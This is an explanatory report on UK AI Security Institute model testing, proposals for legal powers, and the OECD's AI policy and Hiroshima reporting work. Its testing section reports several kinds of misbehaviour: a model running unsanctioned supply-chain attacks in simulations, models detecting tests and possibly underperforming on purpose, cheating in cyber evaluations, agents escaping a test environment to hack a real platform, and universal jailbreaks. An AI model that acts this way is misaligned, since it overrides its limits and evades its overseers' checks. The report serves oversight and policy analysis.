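The trend itself is more reliable. Removing any single model from the data leaves the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Separate software engineering results from METR, an American research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Both sets of tests cover work that a computer can easily check, so they provide little evidence of how quickly AI is improving at jobs where success is harder to define.

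The amount of computation a model may use also affects the result. AISI limited each task to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old and new models, and it acknowledges that this understates what new ones can do. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit. In July, MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quoted AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A government that spends little on testing models may therefore conclude that they are safer than they are.

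### Biology, safeguards and behaviour

In December 2025, AISI published a report summarising its first two years of testing. According to the government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI systems were outperforming researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry. They were also helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done. The second finding is more worrying because making a dangerous substance takes practical skill as well as knowledge, and a lack of that skill has long been one of the obstacles.

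In October 2026 AISI reported on one possible defence, filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data, which it tested on open-weight models that work with proteins. Filtering was effective and left the models' other abilities largely intact, but its effects might not survive fine-tuning. That is a serious weakness for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train it further.

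A common measure of a chatbot's safeguards is how long experts take to find a **universal jailbreak**, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. Computer Weekly reported that this time rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. But AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the effort required.

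The need for several hours of expert work will deter many amateurs but is less of an obstacle to a well-organised group. Once someone shares a working technique, others can use it without repeating the work.

AISI also tests how models behave when no one is trying to misuse them. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI ran simulated cyber tests to see whether it would attack targets that were off limits. Other AI models simulated the surrounding computer systems, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could affect real ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software other people rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) says GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did such things less often.

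The figure doesn't predict how often the model would misbehave for customers, because AISI had turned off the filters designed to block this activity and chose situations similar to those in which other models had already misbehaved. The comparison with older models is more informative, because it suggests that OpenAI's newer model was more capable and more prone to exceed its instructions.

### What testing changes

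In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked how AISI learns of incidents involving AI in critical infrastructure. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI's testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. He did not name any of them, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they were or how many remained.

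OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* is consistent with his account. It describes a programme in which internal and external testers look for jailbreaks and the company fixes what they find, then repeats the old attacks on new models to check that the fixes still work. The document credits external testers in general rather than AISI, but in a programme like this, a tester's findings affect later models as well as the one tested.

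Safeguards are the easiest thing for a company to fix just before launch. If AISI finds a jailbreak in the last week, the company can often block it with a filter. If AISI finds that the model itself is dangerously good at hacking, the company would have to restrict access, retrain the model or delay the launch, all of which cost far more.

British law does not require a company to do any of these things in response to an AISI result. OpenAI was free to release GPT-6 Astra regardless of the simulation results, and did so. In the EU, the Commission could respond to a similar finding with enforceable demands.

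AISI's results also help people who have no control over the model. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says findings go to national security partners and other countries as well as to companies. An early warning can help a hospital or a bank even if the developer changes nothing, because it gives them time to strengthen their defences.

In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So when AISI finds a dangerous ability in a company's closed model, defenders have perhaps half a year before anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

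### What the tests can miss

Four days is a short testing window compared with the 20 business days or more that the EU's Code of Practice suggests is enough for most risks. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took almost two days, so a tester could complete only about two such runs in sequence. Running many copies at once helps, but testers still have little time to study the results, correct a mistake in the set-up and try again. A longer test might have caught the configuration error in Zero Energy.

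The version that AISI tests may also differ from the one customers get. After AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview, it received a newer, substantially improved version under the same name. This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately perform badly to hide an ability.

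This affects some results more than others. A success on Zero Energy is strong evidence of ability, because a model cannot fake breaking into a network. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have deliberately underperformed. Tests of behaviour are the most vulnerable, because a model that treats the scenario as a likely simulation may avoid an attack it would otherwise carry out, or carry one out on the assumption that nobody can be hurt.

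A success can also mislead if the model cheats, for instance by finding a shortcut the designers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read what the model did, which is slow when a single run lasts many hours. AISI has released tools to help with this.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of its evaluations acted against real people in July. The institute resumed most evaluation work around the start of October.

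### Dependence on goodwill

AISI relies on companies for access to their models, which gives it a reason not to offend them. There is little sign so far that this has softened its published findings, which include safety gaps in every leading model it has tested and the unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra. Its decisions about what to publish are harder to assess, because outsiders cannot see which results it left out.

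In September 2026 AISI lost access to models after the White House intervened, and the companies' willingness to co-operate was not enough to prevent it. AISI waited 17 days to regain access, more than four times as long as it spent testing GPT-6.2 Astra. A delay of that length at the wrong moment would have prevented that test entirely.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, and that it faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. They want it to put more effort into work that depends less on early access, such as supporting British firms that check AI systems and developing ways to identify and trace AI agents. Others want Parliament to give AISI legal powers.

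Without early access, AISI could still test models after release, but usually with their safeguards on. To study similar abilities without safeguards, it would have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Based on the gap AISI measured in July, the wait would be four to seven months. At the recent pace, the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete would double within that time.

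## Whether the UK institute should gain legal powers

Britain has no law written for frontier models, so AISI's access to them depends on agreements that companies can end. In autumn 2026 two parliamentary committees called for a new regulator with legal powers. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would make independent testing compulsory.

### What British law already covers

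In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. The medicines regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medical devices, and the Information Commissioner's Office with AI that uses personal data. The white paper gave regulators five principles to apply, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions, but did not make them law. The Commons science committee judged this approach right in May 2024, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that Reynolds said Britain still relies on it.

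Under this approach, general laws apply to AI. If an employer's CV-sorting software turns down women more often than equally qualified men, a rejected applicant can bring a discrimination claim, just as they could if a person had made the decision. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found serious problems with these protections. An applicant may not know that software was involved or may be unable to show what caused the harm, and it may be unclear who is liable.

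The committee made 20 recommendations. They would require due diligence from developers as well as deployers, and ban AI that infers people's emotions, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The committee also wanted a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

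The sector-based approach fits frontier models badly. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network breaks existing law, but no sector regulator is responsible for checking the model's hacking ability before its release. The government has made new laws about particular harms. In his 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, mentioned a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Such laws cover what people do with AI but not how developers test general-purpose models.

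### The promised AI bill

Doubts about voluntary access arose soon after AISI was founded. In May 2024 the Commons science committee reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley summit. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to identify the developers that had refused.

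Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, but did not include a bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would come within a year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. By June 2025 ministers were instead planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, for a later session of Parliament.

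MPs and peers repeatedly called for the institute to gain legal powers. In a Commons debate (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 10th December 2025*, 2025), the MP Iqbal Mohamed argued that existing enforcement assumes a human provides a service and leaves a trail that others can audit, which is often untrue of AI tools. In a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026), a peer said the government was legislating on cyber-security across all sectors but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety. The peer attributed this hesitation to a fear of impeding growth.

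The pressure increased after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In a letter to another committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

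### What the government announced on 12 October 2026

In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan announced several measures. Only one involved legislation, and he said only that the government was considering it.

| Measure | Legislation? | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Better protection of essential services from AI risks | Yes, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Consider changes, such as reporting of near misses |
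| Using frontier AI to find flaws in government systems | No | Extend an existing programme |
| Responding when AI agents cause serious harm | No | Develop plans |
| Checking developers' claims about their systems | No | Explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help |
| AISI's testing before release | No | None; Narayan confirmed that tests of the latest models were under way |

The programme to find flaws was the most developed measure. Two pilots had already found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 government departments. The programme makes the state harder to attack but puts no duty on AI developers. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but no British law requires them to follow that advice.

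A week later the government went further and tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the same bill's new clause much more broadly. In her account, ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their own models, and impose sanctions if they refused. If an energy company used a model, for instance, the model's developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier.

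Both accounts may be accurate, because a clause can give ministers broad powers that they intend to use narrowly. In that case, how much changes will depend on the later regulations. But Smith opposes the clause, and her reading is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's statement six weeks later that independent testing should not become a legal duty. Even on her reading, the powers would go to the government and would depend on a link to an essential service, so AISI would not gain a general right to test frontier models.

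### The committee's ten gaps

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) set out the most detailed case so far for legislation. Seven of the committee's 11 members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party. The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It called for a statutory regulator separate from AISI.

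The committee found ten gaps in the British framework. The remedies below are examples of what would fill each gap, not the committee's recommendations.

| Gap | What would fill it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | Limits set by Parliament or a regulator, such as how much help with a weapon is too much |
| No statutory power of access to models | A duty to provide a model for testing a fixed time before release |
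| No independent verification of safety claims | Outside auditors who can see test records and internal logs |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Minimum security standards for test environments and for models that a company uses only internally |
| No safety evidence required before release | A written case for the model's safety, which an authority receives before launch |
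| No mandatory incident reporting | Legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents and near misses |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Emergency orders that a company can challenge in court |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Extra tests before a developer publishes a model's weights |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Clear rules on whether the developer or the deployer pays for a harm |
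| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protection for staff who report a danger even if nobody has broken the law |

EU law already has some version of most of these remedies, including incident reporting and a power to restrict a model. The main exception is a limit on acceptable risk, which the AI Act leaves each company to propose for itself. A British regulator would face the same problem if Parliament let it halt a release without saying how much risk is too much, and it would have to settle that question during its first dispute.

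The committee thought that five approaches might be needed together:

- **Targeted rules** for known risks. They are clear, but they miss risks that nobody foresaw.
- **A duty on developers to prevent harm.** British workplace safety law already puts a general duty of this kind on employers. It covers unforeseen risks, but developers would find it harder to know when they had done enough.
- **Digital rights**, which would give people protections and remedies when AI harms them.
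- **Criminal penalties for misuse**, which would punish people who use a model to cause harm.
- **International co-operation**, including a convention on AI safety.

The committee also argued on economic grounds that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Using OECD estimates, it said AI could raise output by up to £38 billion a year. That figure covers the benefits of AI in general and does not show how much a regulator would increase or reduce them.

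### Whether the government has replied

The government has not yet published a formal reply. It normally has two months to answer a committee, so the reply is due by about 18 January 2027. Ministers have already commented on the main questions.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted a letter he had just received from AISI when he appeared before senior MPs on 30 November, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In the letter, AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham proposed four principles: human control of AI, transparency from developers, independent verification of how they manage risk, and using AI for good. Verification might involve experts working inside the companies.

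Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed the committee's report, and they do overlap with it on incident reporting and independent checks. But Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation about global guardrails that would continue while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and he did not promise a British law.

Six days later Reynolds was more definite. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also argued that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it acted alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). His position is compatible with Burnham's if the government wants common rules abroad before it makes any at home. It is much harder to reconcile with the committee's report, which is mainly about what Britain can do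 itself in the short and medium term.

### Three options

The government could keep AISI's access voluntary, as Reynolds prefers. A government witness argued in evidence published by the UK Parliament that "static forms of regulation" may not suit AI and that expertise in the public sector comes first. Under a voluntary arrangement, ministers would negotiate when access was in danger.

Parliament could also establish AISI in law, with a right to test models but no power to punish developers or block a release. Kyle's 2024 plan was close to this. A company that refused access would break the law, so Parliament would have to decide who would enforce that law.

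The committee's option is a separate regulator, which could fill one of the ten gaps by having the power to halt a release, while AISI continued its research and testing. The human rights committee also wants a new body, though its concerns are broader than frontier models. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that some peers want emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, has called for testing before release to become the norm, which a government could pursue with or without a law.

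The developers' position is less clear. Burnham said leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had told him that "intervention is needed". A company can want international guardrails and still oppose a British regulator, so this is weak evidence that developers support the committee. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence to its inquiry in October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). They appeared after former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns.

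Companies that sell security products disagree about regulation. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, quotes Richard Wainwright of Okta, who wanted kill switches to be considered for the cyber bill, and Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, who warned against "heavy-handed regulation". Baker also said that compulsory incident reporting would achieve little unless organisations could see in real time what their AI agents were doing.

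### Would a legal right secure access?

Voluntary access has failed in two ways. In 2024 some developers did not provide their models, and a legal right to access would have addressed that directly. In September 2026 the White House asked for models to be held back. If Britain had had an access law, an American company would have had to choose between obeying it and following its own government's request. It might well have followed its own government, since the United States has far more influence over its business. Narayan said AISI's access had survived through talks with the companies and the American government, and a new law would not remove the need for those talks.

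A legal right to test models would also leave out some important ones. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would give it little power over a company that is not selling the model there. Such a law might not have covered Mythos Preview, which Anthropic let AISI test but withheld from the public.

Legal powers could reduce voluntary co-operation. If a law listed what companies had to provide, their lawyers might advise them to withhold anything extra, such as versions of models without safeguards. Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

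Those officials know the companies well, but their fear is still a prediction. The EU cannot yet offer much evidence either way, because the AI Office's enforcement powers over models are only four months old. But Britain could copy the Commission's practice of trying discussion first, and use a legal right only when a company refused to co-operate. Companies would then have a reason to keep the voluntary arrangement working.

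Many of AISI's researchers gave up higher pay to join, and some would probably leave if they had to spend their time preparing legal cases. This is a stronger argument against turning AISI into a regulator than against giving it a right of access, because it might rarely need to use that right.

### Advising and punishing

AISI's testers now help companies fix weak safeguards. A company that expected a fine for each weakness would have a reason to show testers less. With legal powers, AISI would also have to judge whether safeguards it had helped design were adequate.

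Britain already separates these roles in cyber-security. The National Cyber Security Centre helps organisations after an attack, while the Information Commissioner's Office can fine them for failing to protect personal data. In 2023 the two agreed that the centre would pass on information from an organisation it was helping only with that organisation's consent.

A similar arrangement for AI would protect AISI's relationship with developers, but the regulator would then need technical staff of its own. Hiring them would be slow and would probably take people from AISI. If the regulator relied on AISI's results instead, companies would soon treat AISI as part of the regulator. Parliament could compromise by requiring AISI to pass on to the regulator only findings of severe danger that a company had failed to address. Companies would know what AISI would share, and the regulator would still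 hear about the worst cases.

In his October speech, Narayan used the example of the Industrial Revolution to argue that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. Early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate. The example also supports the case for giving AISI legal powers, because the 1833 inspectors could enter a factory without the owner's permission, while AISI has the expertise but cannot demand access.

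Separating the roles therefore seems better than giving AISI the power to punish. The best case is for a limited new law that would keep a right of access in reserve and give emergency powers to a different body. Such a law would have helped with the refusals of 2024, though probably not with the White House's intervention in 2026.

### How much leverage Britain has

Most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledged. Reynolds concluded that no country could pass such a law on its own. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is right about the law, because Britain already requires foreign carmakers and drug companies to meet its standards. Reynolds makes a better point about the practical risk that a company might decide the British market is not worth the trouble.

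Smith makes the same point with figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no law on frontier models, so its 7% had other causes. Some of the four-point gap between Britain and the EU was probably due to the EU's other digital laws, which are stricter than Britain's.

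That is a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than being cut off. The comparison may understate the risk for Britain, whose economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's. But if British law accepted the evidence companies already prepare for the AI Office, complying would cost them little more. A right to test models before release would be a larger demand than the EU routinely makes.

No British law would give ministers much control over Chinese open-weight models, which the committee expects to spread because they are cheap and easy to adopt. AISI can already download and test them, but a regulator could not recall other people's copies.

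## How the OECD observatory gathers information and influences governments and companies

The OECD influences governments and companies by collecting and publishing information. It cannot fine those that ignore its AI principles, and it does not test models. Governments that accept the OECD's Recommendation on AI tell the organisation what they are doing. The observatory shows their policies next to those of other countries, so officials can see where they lag and copy what has worked elsewhere. Since 2025 the OECD has tried something similar with companies by inviting them to publish reports on how they manage risk.

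This can work only if the information is accurate and someone who matters to the government or company, such as a finance minister or a large customer, cares about the comparison.

### The policy database

Most entries in the observatory's policy database begin with a survey, in which OECD staff ask a contact in each government what the country is doing about AI. The contact sends back descriptions and links. OECD analysts write some entries themselves.

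Some contact points list everything their government does on AI, while others list only part of it or do not know what every agency is doing. A country with 60 entries may therefore be no more active than one with 30.

In August 2022 the database held 814 initiatives from 61 countries and the EU. About 30 entries were blank, and some links did not work. Governments had marked 48 initiatives as evaluated, but only four came with an actual evaluation, and 27 had no link to one. OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 or 2020, so it might have been too early to evaluate them. The database has since grown, but it still contains errors, such as the wrong date for AISI's renaming.

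The shortage of evaluations makes it harder for governments to learn from each other what worked. Russo, Mollins and Rispal, in a chapter on AI for an OECD survey of Slovenia's economy, drew partly on the database to suggest six foreign programmes that Slovenia could learn from. They note that three of the six, in Spain, Austria and Finland, have not yet been evaluated. For Britain's programme, BridgeAI, they report £74 million in grants, £49 million in private investment and about 1,000 training courses, but not how much the firms gained.

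The observatory also catalogues tools and metrics that organisations can use to build and run trustworthy AI systems. A newer AI Policy Toolkit helps governments map their existing policies, choose priorities and find examples from other countries.

### The OECD.AI Index

In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published the method behind its OECD.AI Index, which measures how far countries have carried out the Recommendation. An expert group had met eight times over two years to help develop it, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, funded the work.

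The index has five components, one for each of the Recommendation's policy recommendations to governments: research, data and infrastructure, policy, skills, and international co-operation. They draw on 28 indicators, all specific to AI, according to the OECD's technical paper. The OECD first makes the data comparable and estimates missing values. It then converts the indicators to a common scale, gives each a weight and combines them into a score between 0 and 1.

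The scores are relative, so a country's result depends partly on how others perform. A common way to calculate a relative score, used here only as an illustration, is:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If the weakest country has 2 AI patents per million people and the strongest has 12, a third country with 7 scores (7 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2) = 0.5. If the strongest then rises to 22 and the other two stay the same, the third country's score falls to (7 − 2) ÷ (22 − 2) = 0.25. The indicators and data may also change between editions, and the OECD advises care in comparing years.

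Slovenia is an early example of the index in use. Russo and colleagues report that the country scored below the OECD average for 2024. It did comparatively well on digital infrastructure, with plenty of fibre-optic cable and a national supercomputer, and it publishes a lot of AI research for its size. But it scored very low on AI patents, home-grown AI models and venture capital. The survey based its recommendations on these results and other data, and they included more advice for firms that want to adopt AI and easier work permits for specialists from outside the EU. The OECD usually tries to influence a government this way, using published data to identify a weakness and then recommending changes in a survey that ministers and journalists read.

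Anyone can rank countries by their scores, although the OECD says the index is "not intended as a country ranking". A government that scores below average has more reason to act if other people notice.

A larger limitation is that the index's components match the Recommendation's advice to governments but none of its five principles for people who develop or run AI, which include robustness and accountability. A country could raise its score by attracting venture capital without making any AI system safer. The index also covers only OECD members so far, although the organisation hopes to add other adherents as data become available.

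### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The OECD's work with companies began with the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. At a summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 launched a process to respond to the rapid spread of generative AI. In December its digital ministers adopted a package that included a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The code asks them to take 11 actions:

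1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life.
2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Tell the public what systems can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for.
4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
6. Invest in security, including protection against insiders.
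7. Develop reliable ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
8. Prioritise research on reducing risks to safety, security and society.
9. Prioritise AI that helps with major problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Take suitable care over the data they use, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers contains no penalties, and a developer could say it followed the code without explaining how. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 therefore asked the OECD for a way to monitor voluntary use of the code, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit.

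### From open questions to tick boxes

The first version of the Hiroshima reporting framework had 39 questions, most of which asked for answers in an organisation's own words. It set no limit on length. The questions fell under seven themes that together cover the 11 actions:

- identifying and evaluating risk
- managing risk and securing information
- reporting on AI systems
- governing the organisation and handling incidents
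- identifying AI-generated content
- researching and investing in safety
- advancing human and global interests

Organisations could report on one model, the whole company or a mixture. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that 13 of the first 24 reports covered company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one was mainly about models. Eight organisations wrote mostly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find that one report describes the supplier's latest model while the other describes the company's ethics committee.

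On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It keeps the seven themes but separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so each can focus on the questions that fit its role. It also asks about **AI agents**, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human involvement. Organisations can link their answers to the observatory's catalogue to show which tools they use, and can add new tools to it, according to the OECD's launch announcement (2026).

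The most useful change is that several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers. The OECD can count how many organisations say they do something, and readers can see how each one does it. This partly answers a criticism from Bogen and colleagues, who had called for a mix of structured and open questions four months earlier.

### Who has filed

The OECD had published 19 reports by the start of May 2025 and 25 by the end of the year. Of the first 24, nine came from Japanese organisations, seven from American ones, four from the EU and none from Britain. Eighteen of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees, but the others included a preparatory school in South Korea and an advisory firm in Germany with fewer than ten staff.

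Five leading American developers took part, and the table of submissions that Bogen and colleagues compiled shows how much the length of their reports varied:

| Developer | Length of 2025 report |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 pages |
| OpenAI | 30 pages |
| Google | 28 pages |
| Amazon | 23 pages |
| Anthropic | 10 pages |

Meta, xAI and Mistral were not among the first 24 participants in the framework, and neither was any Chinese developer. Meta had also rejected all of the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI most of it, so the framework did little to fill the gaps in what the public knows about these two companies.

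Chinese companies are probably absent for a different reason. The first version's rules required an organisation to be in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI or a jurisdiction that adheres to the Recommendation, and China is none of these. The rules also excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. The number falls to ten if the three EU members among the 13 qualify through the EU's own adherence.

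By the time version 2.0 came out, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not among them, though Anthropic had reported the year before. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026, so at least about 20 of the organisations had not yet kept their pledge.

The OECD first asked for reports for its next analysis by 1 September, but its *Inside AI risk management* now gives a deadline of 15 January 2027. The later deadline will probably bring in more reports, but it also delays the findings in a field where models change within months.

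### What companies report about risk

The OECD (2025) published its first analysis in September 2025, based on 20 reports. Many organisations said they used adversarial testing, and some used AI tools to help examine how their models behave. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for risks to society as a whole. Outside some large companies, few used technical methods such as watermarks or cryptographic signatures to show where content came from.

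The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary on the observatory's blog, adds that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. It also found that firms selling to consumers publish documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses disclose information mainly in contracts. A company that publishes nothing may therefore still inform its customers.

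According to the OECD's 2026 report *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. The scale ranges from a handful of agents for internal research to agent features in thousands of product releases.

| What organisations with agents report | Number out of 26 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| How they deal with agents in risk management over a system's life | 16 | 62% |
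| Risk assessments of the whole system around the model | 8 | 31% |

The last row is the most important, because an agent's risk depends heavily on what it is connected to. The same model is fairly harmless if it can only read a company's calendar, but it could do a lot of damage if it can also send payments and delete files. An organisation that assesses only the model will miss this difference. Eight organisations also consider the agent's tools, data, memory and surroundings. One of them is a company with fewer than ten staff, so this kind of assessment does not require a large safety team.

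These percentages describe a small group of volunteers. A single organisation changes each share by about four percentage points, and the results do not show how common the practices are in the industry. Organisations may also follow practices they did not report. Even so, it is worrying that under a third of them described assessing the whole system, since organisations that volunteer to write about their risk management are likely to be more careful than average.

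### Official findings and blog posts

The September 2025 analysis is an official OECD publication. The 2026 counts come from blog posts by OECD staff, each with a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the OECD or its members. The counts are still useful because the staff took them from the reports and anyone can check them, but they are early results, and the full analysis will come after the January deadline.

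The observatory's blog also publishes guest posts, with the same notice. In July 2026 Paula Goldman, an executive at the software company Salesforce, wrote *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (HAIP is the framework's common abbreviation). Salesforce was one of the first companies to file a report, and Goldman says the company contributed to version 2.0. The post is good evidence of why a company takes part, but Salesforce has an interest in persuading customers that its report is valuable.

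Later that month, in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, Lee Tiedrich, a professor who also runs a consultancy, argued that current tests often fail to predict how AI performs in real use. This too is one expert's opinion, though it appears on an OECD website.

Bogen and colleagues write that "some observers" have called the framework a "quiet revolution". The phrase appears in the title of a guest post by academics on the OECD's own blog, and the blog's summary of the 2025 analysis uses almost the same words. That summary also says that transparency is becoming "a norm, not an exception". Voluntary participation by twenty organisations is not enough to show this, especially since several of the largest developers did not take part.

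### What public reports can and cannot prove

The framework's main advantage is that anyone can read the reports. The EU's AI Office learns far more about a model than the OECD does, but it learns this from companies' unpublished reports, which a hospital choosing between two AI suppliers cannot see. The hospital can read both suppliers' Hiroshima reports, if they have filed them, and ask about anything that only one supplier mentions.

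The hospital should not treat either report as proof. Under the OECD's disclaimer, each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its answers, and a listing is not an endorsement or a certification that the organisation follows the code. Companies are told to leave out confidential information, which probably includes many of the details that would show how well a safeguard works.

Bogen and colleagues studied the first 24 reports and found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Companies described their testing but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The answers lacked detail partly because some questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. For example, companies said they had privacy policies but gave little detail about how they kept personal information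 out of a model's answers.

The study also found that developers under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms, despite having more staff to write the answers. Some just linked to documents they had already published. That saves work, but a company can change a linked page later, and readers cannot tell what the page contained when the company filed.

Bogen and colleagues had some connections to the companies they studied. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, give Brookings unrestricted donations, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time of publication. Brookings says donors had no influence on the findings. The study is broadly favourable to the framework, and these connections are a reason for some caution about its praise, though less reason to doubt its criticism of large developers.

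Version 2.0 makes answers easier to compare, but ticked boxes are no easier to verify than written answers. They could also make a weak practice look better, because a company that tests an agent once before launch might tick the same box as a company that monitors its agent every day. Only their written answers would show the difference.

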